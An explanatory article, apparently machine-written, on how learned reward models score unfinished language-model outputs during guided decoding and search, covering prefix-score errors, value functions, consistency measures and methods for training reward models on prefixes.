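# Errors of Learned Reward Models on Unfinished Outputs, and Designs with Several Evaluators

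## What does it mean to score an unfinished output?

A reward model is a learned model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number representing the answer's quality. Developers use reward models to train language models and to choose among their outputs. Most reward models learn from finished answers, but many methods use them to score unfinished ones, because an early score can change the rest of the answer.

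Take a language model halfway through a school problem: a train leaves at 14:10 and covers 150 km at 60 km/h, so when does it arrive? The output so far reads "The journey takes 150/60 hours." A decoding program (the software that turns a language model's probabilities into text) samples three candidates for the next sentence:

- "That is 2.5 hours, or 2 hours 30 minutes."
- "That is 2.5 hours, or 2 hours 50 minutes."
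- "The distance is in kilometres and the speed in kilometres per hour, so the units agree."

The program attaches each candidate to the text before it, runs the reward model on the result and keeps the candidate with the highest score. The sentence with "50 minutes" contains a mistake and leads to a wrong arrival time unless a later sentence corrects it. The remark about units is harder to score because it is true but doesn't help reach the answer, and its value depends on what this language model would write next. A useful score for a prefix (all the tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, written so far) therefore has to be some kind of forecast.

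### From preference pairs to a score

The usual training data are pairs of answers. HH-RLHF, a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, holds 112,000 training examples, each with a prompt, two responses and a crowd worker's verdict on which is better. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, describes the standard build: a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

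loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one and r the score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. If y⁺ scores 2 higher than y⁻, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if y⁻ scores 2 higher.

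The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so the scores have no absolute scale, and adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss. A transformer of this type emits a number at every token, but as Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, standard training uses only the number at the last token. The earlier numbers can be read as scores for an unfinished answer, but they may not mean anything. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that this training permits arbitrary scores for prefixes.

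An outcome reward model scores the finished output as a single unit. In mathematics and code, its labels often record whether the final answer was correct, with no human preference involved. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps. A step score can be understood in two ways, which give different scores in the train problem. A label for the step alone would give the remark about units full marks. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the score as the probability that the final answer is correct given the steps so far. For the same remark, this is the share of continuations that end at 16:40.

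### The distribution to aim at

One could simply look for the output with the highest reward. The trouble, as *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) explains, is that an unconstrained search can settle on unnatural text that the base model (the language model that proposes the text) would almost never produce and that happens to score well. Most of the theory therefore aims at a compromise, the target distribution:

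q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here p is the base model's probability for the whole output, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 10 the target distribution favours the better one by a factor of only 1.1, at β = 1 by 2.7, and at β = 0.1 by about 22,000. A very large β gives back the base model, and a β near zero leaves only the outputs with the highest reward. (Notation varies. Rashid and colleagues multiply the reward by β, so their β is the inverse of this one.)

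The formula is also the exact solution of a common training objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. This divergence is the average value of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new distribution and its probability under the base model, taken over outputs of the new distribution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any candidate distribution, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the candidate's KL divergence from q. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the candidate is q, so only q maximises the objective.

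Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. It is still possible to sample from q using only finished outputs, by drawing a complete output from the base model, accepting it with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), and repeating until one is accepted. But the number of attempts grows with the largest ratio of an output's target probability to its base probability. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that this ratio can reach 2^H, where H is the number of decisions in the output, even when no single decision needs its probability more than doubled. For a hundred decisions, that is about 10^30 attempts. The theoretical case for scoring unfinished outputs is that guidance at each decision could avoid nearly all of these attempts.

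### Where partial scores enter

Best-of-N avoids scoring unfinished outputs. The program draws N complete outputs independently, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model scores only complete outputs, as it was built to do, but the program spends compute finishing every output, even one that goes wrong in its second sentence.

At the opposite extreme, a program can use a score for every token. An early and much-discussed example is the method of Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*. At each position ARGS takes the k tokens that the base model finds most likely, appends each to the text so far and computes

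score = base model's own score for the token + w · r(text so far + token)

It then keeps the token with the highest total, or samples in proportion to the exponentiated totals. The reward model behind r was trained only on finished HH-RLHF answers. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, ARGS raised the average reward on HH-RLHF prompts by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The same reward model both steered the decoding and measured the result, so this gain mainly confirms that ARGS raises the reward it optimizes. In a more independent test, GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts and rated ARGS better than or equal to the baseline in 64.33% of cases, a more modest result. The average reward rose with w up to a point, then fell. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) describes a slightly earlier method that also reweights the top k tokens, but with a reward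 model trained on every prefix of its training texts.

Scoring ten candidates per token requires 1,280 scores for a 128-token answer. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed scoring blocks of tokens instead. The program samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest prefix score and repeats until the answer ends. If the block is as long as the whole answer, this is the same as best-of-K. In the paper's experiments, blockwise selection matched the reward of best-of-K with a K up to ten times smaller. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), which balances several rewards and reports the worst of them, found that four candidates per 16-token block were enough to beat best-of-16 on 256-token answers. The blockwise method generated 1,024 tokens per answer, compared with 4,096 for best-of-16,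 not counting the computation for scoring.

Beam search keeps several unfinished outputs at once. In mathematical reasoning, it usually works step by step. The program extends each of its K partial solutions by several possible next steps, scores all the extensions and keeps the K highest-scoring ones. A bad score does more lasting damage here than in best-of-N. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that once a search has dropped every prefix of a correct solution, later computation can't recover it. They call a partial check sound if it rejects a prefix only when every completion fails. Pruning is safe only when the check is sound, and learned scores generally aren't guaranteed to be.

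Early stopping uses partial scores to save computation. As *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) describes it, speculative rejection starts like best-of-N but permanently drops low-scoring candidates midway. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) goes further and scores a reasoning step after its first few tokens, so the reward model's input ends in a fragment of a sentence.

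In reinforcement learning, the partial scores change the language model's weights, and so affect all its later outputs. The simplest version gives one reward at the end of an answer, which doesn't show which sentences contributed to it. Rewards for segments or steps narrow this down. Nikulkov measures each token's contribution as the difference between the scores at neighbouring tokens, so the contributions add up to the final reward. He tried this on a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The score from a reward model specially trained on prefixes dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct ones after it, while an ordinary reward model's score fluctuated throughout. He suggests adding up the contributions over sentences or steps, since those of single tokens may be too noisy.

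### The value of a prefix

These uses all depend on what a perfect score for a prefix would be. The standard choice is the value function, which Mudgal and colleagues define as the expected reward of the finished response when the base model writes the rest. When the reward is a yes or no, the value is a probability. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), for instance, it is the probability that the completed answer will be safe. The value depends on both the prefix and the model, so the same half-finished proof has a higher value if the model completing it is good at mathematics than if it is weak.

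To hit the target distribution, the average has to run over exp(r/β) instead of over the reward itself. Write W(prefix) for the base model's average of exp(r/β) over all completions of that prefix, and let a sampler choose each next token t with probability p(t | prefix) · W(prefix + t) / W(prefix). Three lines show that this is exact:

1. The probabilities add up to 1, because W(prefix) is the base model's average of W(prefix + t) over the next token.
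2. In the product of these probabilities along a whole output y, every intermediate W cancels, which leaves p(y | x) · W(y) / W(empty prefix).
3. For a finished output W(y) is exp(r(x, y)/β), and W(empty prefix) is Z(x), so the product equals q(y | x).

A program with exact values could therefore sample from a distribution it could not compute directly, by writing one token at a time without revising earlier tokens.

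It matters which value the program uses. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two prefixes. Every completion from prefix A gets a reward of 0.1, while 5% of the base model's completions from prefix B get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

| | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Reward of the best continuation | 0.1 | 1 |
| W at β = 1 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
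| W at β = 0.1 | 2.72 | 1,102 |

A's average reward is twice B's, but B's best continuation scores ten times as high as A's. W ranks the prefixes by their average reward when β is large and by their best continuation when β is small. Suppose the base model is equally likely to produce either prefix and β is 0.1. A sampler that puts the average reward into the exponent, as Mudgal and colleagues do, chooses A 62% of the time. The exact sampler chooses A 0.2% of the time, and after B it almost always finds the completion worth 1. Their rule is optimal for the objective they state, which weighs one token at a time, but it does not produce the target distribution over whole outputs.

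Neither number is right in general, because the better choice depends on how the text will be finished. A is better if the base model will complete the chosen prefix without further guidance, while B is better if a good search will keep choosing the continuations.

Confusing the average reward of a prefix's continuations with the reward of its best continuation can ruin a search even when the scores contain no error. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case with strings of binary digits, for example of length 20, that are all equally likely under the base model. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. A string that starts with 1 always earns about 0.002. For prefixes of up to ten digits, the exact average is twice as high for those that start with 1 as for those that start with 0. Beam search on these averages with up to 512 beams therefore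 earns only about 0.002, whereas a sampler that weights outputs by their reward earns at least 1/3 on average. If the search had used best-continuation values, a single beam would have found the optimum.

Practitioners still use averages because they are easy to estimate. If the base model completes a prefix a few times (each completion is a rollout), the mean result is an unbiased estimate of the average. But those few rollouts may not include the best continuation, which even in the toy case appears in only one in twenty rollouts from B.

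It is less clear how much the distinction matters on real tasks. Zhou and colleagues used both kinds of value to guide Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model solved 43.9% of the problems unguided, 45.3% when guided by the average reward, and 46.7% when guided by an estimate of W. Both gains were small, but guidance by the average reward moved the output much further from the base model, with a KL divergence of 26.8 compared with 8.69 for W. The two methods also differed in their training data and loss, so these differences can't be attributed to the choice of value alone.

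### What can go wrong

Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing exact values is typically intractable, so programs use a heuristic or a learned approximation instead. Three separate problems follow, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The score may be wrong for the prefix. A reward model trained only on complete answers has not been trained to give sensible scores to unfinished ones such as "The journey takes 150/60 hours."

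Errors may also compound. The terms in the three lines above cancel only if the values are consistent from one token to the next. Estimated values are not exactly consistent, so a small factor remains at each decision, and an output can contain hundreds of decisions.

Choosing by score may also select for the reward model's errors. Suppose ten candidate sentences are equally good and the model's scores scatter around their true value, too high as often as too low. The errors average zero over the ten, but the program keeps the sentence with the highest score, which is the one the model overrates most.

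## Why do reward models trained on finished outputs misjudge unfinished ones?

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on finished answers can give a prefix any score. They write the score of a text as the sum of its tokens' contributions. Training can determine the total for a finished answer, but infinitely many sets of contributions add up to that total.

Take an answer of three tokens with a finished score of 2:

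| Contributions of the tokens | Score after one token | Score after two tokens | Finished score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, −9, 6 | 5 | −4 | 2 |

The training loss is the same for all three rows, because it depends only on the last column.

The paper's example extends the first row to any length. The reward model scores every prefix 0 and adds the whole reward at the last token. In token-by-token guidance, a program multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by exp(w · r). If r is 0 for every candidate, that factor is always 1, so the "guided" program samples exactly as the base model would until the last token. Scoring ten candidates per token before then would use compute without changing how the program samples.

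A reward model that ranks finished answers perfectly could also make the program stop far too early or far too late. When one of the candidates is the marker that ends the answer, the program compares the score of a finished answer with the scores of unfinished ones. Adding 5 points to the score of every finished answer leaves the training loss unchanged, but with w = 1 it multiplies the odds of stopping by about 148.

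The argument so far concerns only what the loss permits. The theorem assumes that training can set each text's score independently, but a real network uses the same weights to score prefixes and finished answers. Finished answers also vary in length. "The journey takes 2.5 hours" is a complete answer to one question and the first half of an answer to another. How badly real networks generalise to prefixes is an empirical question.

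The experiments of Rashid and colleagues suggest that the worst case isn't typical. They compared the token-by-token method ARGS with ordinary sampling and best-of-10. On summaries of Reddit posts, ARGS achieved 73% of best-of-10's reward gain over ordinary sampling. It achieved 28% on HH-RLHF dialogue and 14% on UltraFeedback, a dataset of more varied instructions. Each average is based on 100 outputs, and neither of the two smaller gains is clearly distinguishable from zero. ARGS also always took the top-scoring token, which may account for part of the difference between it and ordinary sampling. Still, completely arbitrary prefix scores would probably not have produced the result on summaries.

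The same paper reports a small comparison with human judgement. Two people chose the more promising summary in each of 40 pairs, some of them cut short. The full-sequence reward model agreed with their choices in 50% of cases at a quarter of the length, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters and 80% for whole summaries. There were only ten pairs at each length, even before ties were removed, so these figures are mainly illustrative.

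### Score consistency

To measure prefix errors, one needs to know what a good prefix score would look like. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, propose a property that they call score consistency. For any two responses y¹ and y² to the same prompt, padded to the same length,

if r(y¹) ≥ r(y²), then r(first t tokens of y¹) ≥ r(first t tokens of y²) for every t.

The better of two finished responses must also score at least as high as the other at every earlier point. This condition is attractive because it would make greedy search work. The best response would have the best prefix at every length, so a program that always keeps the highest-scoring continuation would find it, whether the program scored tokens, blocks or sentences.

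An example with three responses shows that the requirement is too strict. Suppose two responses begin with prefix A and receive rewards of 9 and 1, while the third begins with prefix B and receives 4.

- The response worth 9 beats the one worth 4, so A must score at least as high as B.
- The response worth 4 beats the one worth 1, so B must score at least as high as A.

Both conditions hold only if A and B tie. The same argument applies whenever the quality ranges of two prefixes overlap, which they nearly always do in practice, since almost any opening can lead to a good answer or to nonsense. Taken literally, score consistency therefore requires nearly all prefixes of the same length to have the same score. A model that scores every prefix 0 satisfies it for responses of equal length but gives no guidance. The argument about greedy search relies on the unstated assumption that no ties occur.

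An accurate forecast also violates the property. If A's two endings are equally likely, A's value is 5, which is higher than B's 4, although one of A's endings is worse than B's. A search should probably start with A, and a score that favours A is not a mistake.

Score consistency is more useful as a measurable tendency. Xie and colleagues cut pairs of answers from HH-RLHF to their first t tokens and measured the agreement rate, which is how often a reward model gave the preferred answer's prefix the higher score. For reward models trained on finished answers, the rate was 57% at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where chance would give 50%. The average gap between the two scores widened with length. With UltraRM-13B, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, the gap reached 63% of its maximum after 15 tokens. The much smaller DeBERTa-v3-large needed about 35 tokens to reach the same share.

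### What a low agreement rate is made of

The reward model can disagree with the dataset's labels for three reasons, so the 60% figure does not mean that it misjudges prefixes 40% of the time. It may misjudge the prefix. It may misjudge even the complete answer, since the standard is the dataset's labels and not the model's own final scores. Or the prefix may not reveal which answer will turn out better.

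The last of these must matter a lot at 5 tokens, when many answers have hardly begun. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the prefixes in place of human judges, and it agreed with the dataset labels on fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. A rate below 50% seems low for such a capable judge, and one likely reason is that some pairs open with the same few words and a tie counts as a failure to match. The reward models agreed with GPT-4 about prefixes more than 65% of the time at every length, more often than they agreed with the labels.

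Nikulkov's 2026 experiments help separate the three parts. He trained ordinary reward models on three preference datasets and tested each on held-out pairs from the same dataset, using whole answers and then only the first half of each. He also trained a variant with extra loss terms that push the score at every token towards the final score. The figures are shares of pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score.

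| Dataset | Whole answers, ordinary model | First halves, ordinary model | First halves, variant trained on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 53.3% | 66.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 81.1% | 52.6% | 76.1% |
| Skywork | 92.6% | 53.4% | 84.6% |

On HH-RLHF, the ordinary model falls 46.7 points short of perfect agreement halfway through. It would miss 27.8 of those points even on finished answers, because of its own errors and because crowd workers' verdicts are noisy. Another 12.8 points must be prefix error, since the variant recovered them from the same half-answers. The remaining 6.1 points are some mixture of real uncertainty about the second half and errors that the variant still makes. For Skywork, the same subtraction gives 7.4, 31.2 and 8.0 points. (The parts needn't add up so neatly pair by pair, but the proportions are informative.)

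So prefix error is the smaller part of the shortfall on noisy dialogue data and by far the larger part on cleaner data. The ordinary models scored about 53% on half-answers from all three datasets, even though their accuracy on whole answers ranged from 72% to 93%.

Nikulkov's result calls for caution because each answer was cut at half its length, so longer answers had longer first halves, and a model trained on these halves could use length as a clue. Xie and colleagues removed this clue by giving both prefixes the same number of tokens. Their training method for prefixes raised the rate to at most 64.7% at 50 tokens, so most of the remaining gap to 100% on HH-RLHF probably can't be closed.

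Larger models did somewhat better without any special training. In Nikulkov's further runs on the Skywork data, ordinary reward models built on Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters got 48% to 52% of half-answers right, no better than guessing. Those with 14 and 32 billion both reached 60.1%. On whole answers, the models scored 84% to 94%.

### Where the errors come from

One cause is that the training data contain no incomplete text. The effect depends on how a program obtains the score. Nikulkov used the numbers his models produced at ordinary tokens in the middle of the answer, where training had given them no meaning, and they fluctuated as a result. For the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the typical change from one token to the next (the root mean square) was about 3 points. That is more than most single tokens could matter, since in the Bradley-Terry model a 3-point gap between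 two finished answers means a 95% probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

A program can avoid this by submitting the prefix as if it were a whole answer, with an end marker attached. The input then looks like the data the model was trained on, but the score only estimates how good the answer would be if it stopped there, and an answer that stops at "The journey takes 150/60 hours, which" is a bad one. If every candidate loses the same amount for being unfinished, the ranking doesn't change, but the penalty can distort the ranking when some candidates look more finished than others.

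Cutting outputs at fixed lengths makes misjudgment likely because the cuts break sentences and sometimes words. Suppose the earlier train problem continues with "2 hours 30 minutes" and a block of tokens ends after the digit 3. The candidate then reads "2 hours 3", which looks like an error, although the next character would make it correct. Another candidate may look tidy because it happens to end on a full stop after a vague but harmless remark. The difference in their scores then depends partly on where the cut fell. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) found that 32-token blocks often cut a mathematical reasoning step in two, so they doubled the block length to 64.

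Cascade reward sampling tries to cut where the text has a natural break. The base model writes until the entropy of its next-token distribution (a measure of how uncertain the next token is) exceeds a threshold. The reasoning behind this is that the next token is fairly predictable inside a phrase and much less so at the start of a new one. Only then does the program score the segment, and it keeps or rejects the segment as a whole. Xie and colleagues ran this method alongside others, all with reward models that had no training on prefixes:

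| When the program scores the text | Dialogue, 8B model: win or tie against base model | School mathematics, 3B model: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never (base model) | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| Every token, ARGS | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Every token, beam search | 59.0% | 63.5% |
| At points of high uncertainty, cascade reward sampling | 65.7% | 62.5% |
| Every 30 tokens, beam search | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Only at the end, best-of-16 | 67.3% | 70.5% |

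GPT-4 judged the results in both columns. The mathematics figures are all multiples of half a percent, which suggests 200 problems and a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small differences in that column mean little. But the best method, choosing among finished solutions, raised the share of correct answers by 9 points, while the worst, ARGS, lowered it by 6.5. With a smaller base model of 1 billion parameters, the changes were +9.5 and −8.5.

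Cascade reward sampling clearly beat token-by-token scoring on dialogue, but natural breaks may not be the reason. Beam search with fixed 30-token blocks, which ignore natural breaks, did equally well on dialogue and slightly better on mathematics. That search also kept eight candidates at once, so where the pieces ended wasn't the only difference between the methods. The two beam searches are easier to compare because they differed only in block length, and the longer blocks gained 7 points on dialogue and 2 on mathematics. Scoring longer pieces seems to help, but the table can't isolate the effect of ending them at natural breaks.

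Length causes errors even when the text breaks cleanly. Early scores lie close together, so a small error that would be harmless near the end can reverse the ranking of two candidates. Comparisons between prefixes of different lengths are worse. A candidate sentence of 8 tokens and one of 40 can score differently simply because the model has more text to go on in one case. A cut-off chosen by looking at finished answers, such as "reject anything below 2", may likewise be far too strict or too lenient at token 20. Nikulkov found a pattern of this kind even in the variant trained on prefixes. Its early scores were too low for preferred answers and too high for rejected ones, and both biases shrank as the text grew. A cautious forecast should behave roughly this way, starting near the average and moving away as evidence comes in, but this makes it unsuitable to apply the same fixed threshold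 to early and final scores.

The last cause is that some of the information that determines an answer's quality doesn't exist yet, which isn't a defect of the reward model. "Rome" is a correct answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" until the next words turn it into "Rome, GA", a city in the American state of Georgia. Nikulkov's variant lowered its score when the wrong suffix arrived, which is the best it could do. He also noticed that for rejected answers, the error of the partial scores, measured against the final score, shrank quickly at first and then slowly. He suggests that the quick phase comes from false statements, which are visible as soon as they are written, and the slow phase from missing content, because an answer that hasn't mentioned the main point may still do so. The variant's score often still jumped by a large amount at the last token, since only the end marker rules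 out another sentence.

Training can remove errors that come from unfamiliar input, and choosing better points to cut the output can remove some errors that come from broken text. When information is missing, even the best possible score is only an average over what the base model might write next.

### Evidence that partial scores carry information

Quamar and colleagues, however, found that the scores of partial answers correlated with their final scores, and more strongly as the answers grew. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50 prompts from HH-RLHF in up to 128 tokens, and scored each answer after every 32 tokens. The Pearson correlation with the final score, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, rose from 0.51 after 32 tokens to 0.97 after 96. Kendall's τ, which compares only rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there were no ties, 71% of pairs of answers were already in their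 final order after 32 tokens, and 92% after 96.

The scorer, which the paper calls a process reward model, was a version of DeBERTa-v3-large trained on general preference data, with no special training on steps or prefixes. The result is more relevant here because this was an ordinary reward model. Its score after 32 tokens was fairly predictive of its score for the finished output.

Quamar and colleagues' result differs from Nikulkov's 53% partly because the two studies compare the partial score with different things. Nikulkov used people's choices, while Quamar and colleagues used the reward model's own final score. If a reward model overrates a chatty tone, it may do so at token 32 and again at token 128, and the shared mistake raises the correlation. A high correlation shows that the score is stable, but the score may still be wrong. The models also differ. DeBERTa produces one score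 for whatever text it receives, so its score for a partial text isn't an intermediate output that training ignored.

The experimental setup also inflates the later correlations. After three blocks, at least three quarters of the final text is already written, and any answer that ended earlier has identical partial and final scores. With a limit of 128 tokens, some of the "final" answers were probably also cut off. If the calculation pooled all 50 prompts, differences between prompts would raise the correlation further. For example, a harmful request may get answers that score low throughout, but this doesn't help a program choose between two answers to the same request.

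Choosing between candidates for the third block is also harder than the figure of 0.97 suggests. In blockwise search, those candidates share their first 64 tokens, so their scores differ only because of the newest text. Quamar and colleagues found that the variance in sampled candidates' scores fell by almost half from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. If the errors don't shrink as fast, the ranking of late candidates becomes less reliable even as the correlation for whole prefixes rises.

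Their results with search are stronger evidence that the scores of 32-token openings carry information. They used the same DeBERTa model to choose among candidate blocks and drew most of the samples for the first blocks, for example 64 candidates for the first block and only 8 for the last. On HH-RLHF, this beat best-of-30 for all eight language models they tried, with the same number of generated tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 preferred the guided answers to the base model's in 78.0% of cases, compared with 68.7% for best-of-30. Schedules that drew most of the samples for the last blocks reached only 72.0%. If the scores of the openings had been noise, moving samples to the first block would not have helped.

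GPT-4.1, however, was instructed to judge only how harmless the answers were. The first sentence of an answer to a harmful request usually shows whether the model will refuse or comply, so harmlessness is about the easiest quality to recognise early. In the mathematics experiments above, where the final answer may depend on the last line, waiting until the end gave the best results.

Partial scores that correlate only moderately with final scores can be good enough for discarding weak candidates but are a poor basis for choosing a single one. Speculative rejection drops weak candidates midway and chooses among the rest by the scores of their finished answers, so it only needs the eventual winner to stay out of the bottom of the partial ranking. If partial and final scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.51, the value after 32 tokens, then dropping the lower half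 of 30 candidates at that point has about a one in eight chance of losing the eventual best one. If the program instead commits to the candidate with the best opening and lets the base model finish it, the expected gain over an average answer is only 51% of what it would get by finishing all 30 and picking the best.

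## Can a reward model be trained to judge unfinished outputs?

Nikulkov's results on half-answers show that extra training on prefixes helps. But this training requires a target score for every prefix, and researchers disagree about what that score should be.

### Correct so far, or likely to end well?

A backward-looking score measures whether the text so far is correct, while a forward-looking score measures how the output is likely to end. The example below compares three possible opening steps for the problem "What is the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5?", whose answer is 1. The percentages are invented for a case where a small language model writes the rest of the solution.

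| Opening step | Correct? | Completions that reach the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "7² = 49 and 7³ = 343." | Yes | 30% |
| "7 leaves remainder 2, and 2⁴ = 16 leaves remainder 1." | Yes | 90% |
| "7 leaves remainder 3, and 3⁴ = 81 leaves remainder 1." | No | 85% |

The powers of 7 are correct but nearly useless, so a backward-looking score gives them full marks and a forward-looking score rates them low. The step with "remainder 3" contains a mistake, but the usual argument still gives 1 from there, so a forward-looking score rates it almost as highly as the sound step.

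Both readings are in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that step labels usually record whether a step is correct, not whether the model is on the right path. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* takes the forward-looking view. The forward-looking score is the natural choice for search, because a correct step that doesn't help reach a solution takes up a place that a better candidate could have had. Backward-looking scores make more sense when someone will rely on the reasoning itself. They also don't depend, at least by definition, on which model writes the rest.

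### Giving every prefix the label of the whole answer

The cheapest training method needs no new data. In their 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues cut both answers of a preference pair after i tokens and assume that the winner's prefix also beats the loser's. For each length i the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, first i tokens of y⁺) − r(x, first i tokens of y⁻) )

Guided decoding with the resulting model is called PARGS. The inherited label is often wrong for a single pair, since the losing answer may have started better and gone wrong later, but these cases should average out with enough data. The paper's Lemma 2 states that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, σ(r(a) − r(b)) equals the probability that an answer starting with prefix a beats an answer starting with prefix b. The score is then a forecast about the answers in the dataset, which may differ a lot from what the base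 model would write.

The lemma also assumes that one number per prefix can represent all these probabilities, which isn't always possible. Suppose prefix A leads with equal probability to answers of quality 2, 4 or 9, prefix B to 1, 6 or 8, and prefix C to 3, 5 or 7. A's answer beats B's in five of the nine combinations, B's beats C's in five, and C's beats A's in five. The scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. It is unclear how often real preference data behave like this.

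Theorem 3 in the same paper shows that the sampler's guided next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two target distributions, one over prefixes of length i and one over prefixes of length i − 1. This result is weaker than it may sound. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the result holds for arbitrary prefix scores. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler doesn't reproduce the single target distribution over whole outputs, which would require a sum over all completions.

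Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, then found a counterexample to their own earlier method. It has four answers to one prompt. The best answer and two bad ones begin with prefix A, and a fairly good answer begins with prefix B. The dataset holds three comparisons:

- The best answer (A) beats the fairly good one (B).
- The fairly good answer (B) beats one bad answer (A).
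- The fairly good answer (B) beats the other bad answer (A).

Under inherited labels, A wins one comparison and B wins two, so the trained model has σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1/3 and scores B 0.69 higher than A. At a guidance weight of 1, that doubles the odds of B, although the best answer starts with A. If the dataset had 50 bad answers instead of two, guidance would multiply the odds of B by 50, even though the best answer would be just as good.

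Whether this counts as an error depends on the base model. If the model would continue A with each of the three answers equally often, B is a sensible choice for a program that can't steer the later tokens. If the model would nearly always write the best answer, the score is wrong on any reading that takes it to reflect how the output will turn out, because it penalises A for bad answers that this model would rarely produce.

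In practice, training a reward model with inherited labels, as PARGS does, worked better than using a full-sequence reward model unchanged, as ARGS does. PARGS achieved 107% of best-of-10's reward gain over ordinary sampling on Reddit summaries, 34% on dialogue and 29% on UltraFeedback. ARGS achieved 73%, 28% and 14%. Only the difference on summaries is clearly larger than the noise. Part of that difference comes from sampling, since a greedy version of PARGS, which is closer to ARGS, reached 94%.

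### Regression on the final reward

A reward model can also learn to predict the final reward directly from each prefix, with the loss

loss = ( V(prefix) − r(finished output) )²

The best prediction under this loss is the average reward of the outputs that start with the prefix. If half of those outputs get a reward of 9 and half get 1, the loss is lowest at V = 5. The loss there is still 16, so a high training loss doesn't mean that the predictions are bad.

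The average that the model learns depends on who wrote the endings. Deng and Raffel took prefixes from existing texts, so their model learns an average over the dataset. Mudgal and colleagues had the base model write the endings, so their model learns the base model's value function. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for mathematics called an outcome-supervised value model. Every step of a solution is labeled 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

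The typical error here is penalising a correct step for a later mistake. A flawless opening step gets a 0 if the solution fails on its last line, and only other solutions with a similar opening can correct this. After a few steps, almost every prefix in the data is unique, so the model has to generalise from prefixes that only look similar. Temporal-difference learning reduces the noise by using the model's own score one token later as the target. It also pushes neighbouring scores towards consistency, which keeps errors from compounding, but any error in the later score becomes part of the target.

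### Rollouts from each prefix

A program can label each step with the share of correct answers among several rollouts from that step, instead of relying on a single ending. This target is much more direct, but it has a lot of sampling error when there are few rollouts.

If a step's true success probability is q, the share of 8 rollouts that succeed has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/8), which is 0.18 at q = 0.5 and 0.11 at q = 0.9. Suppose two candidate steps have true success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a large difference for a search. Eight rollouts each would rank them correctly 72% of the time, tie them 14% of the time and reverse them 14% of the time. Halving the standard error takes 32 rollouts per step. Even with 8 per step, labeling a ten-step solution takes 80 completions.

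These errors are as often too high as too low, so a network trained on many similar prefixes can average them out. Rounding the labels removes this advantage. According to Gan and colleagues, the dataset Math-Shepherd judges a step by whether sampled continuations can reach the correct answer. If one success in eight is enough for a positive label, the probability of getting one is 1 − (1 − q)⁸:

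| True success probability | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% |

With more data, the model would only learn this curve more accurately, and the curve gives nearly the same value to a prefix that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds nine times in ten. Rollouts also reward luck, so the step with "remainder 3" would get a positive label almost every time.

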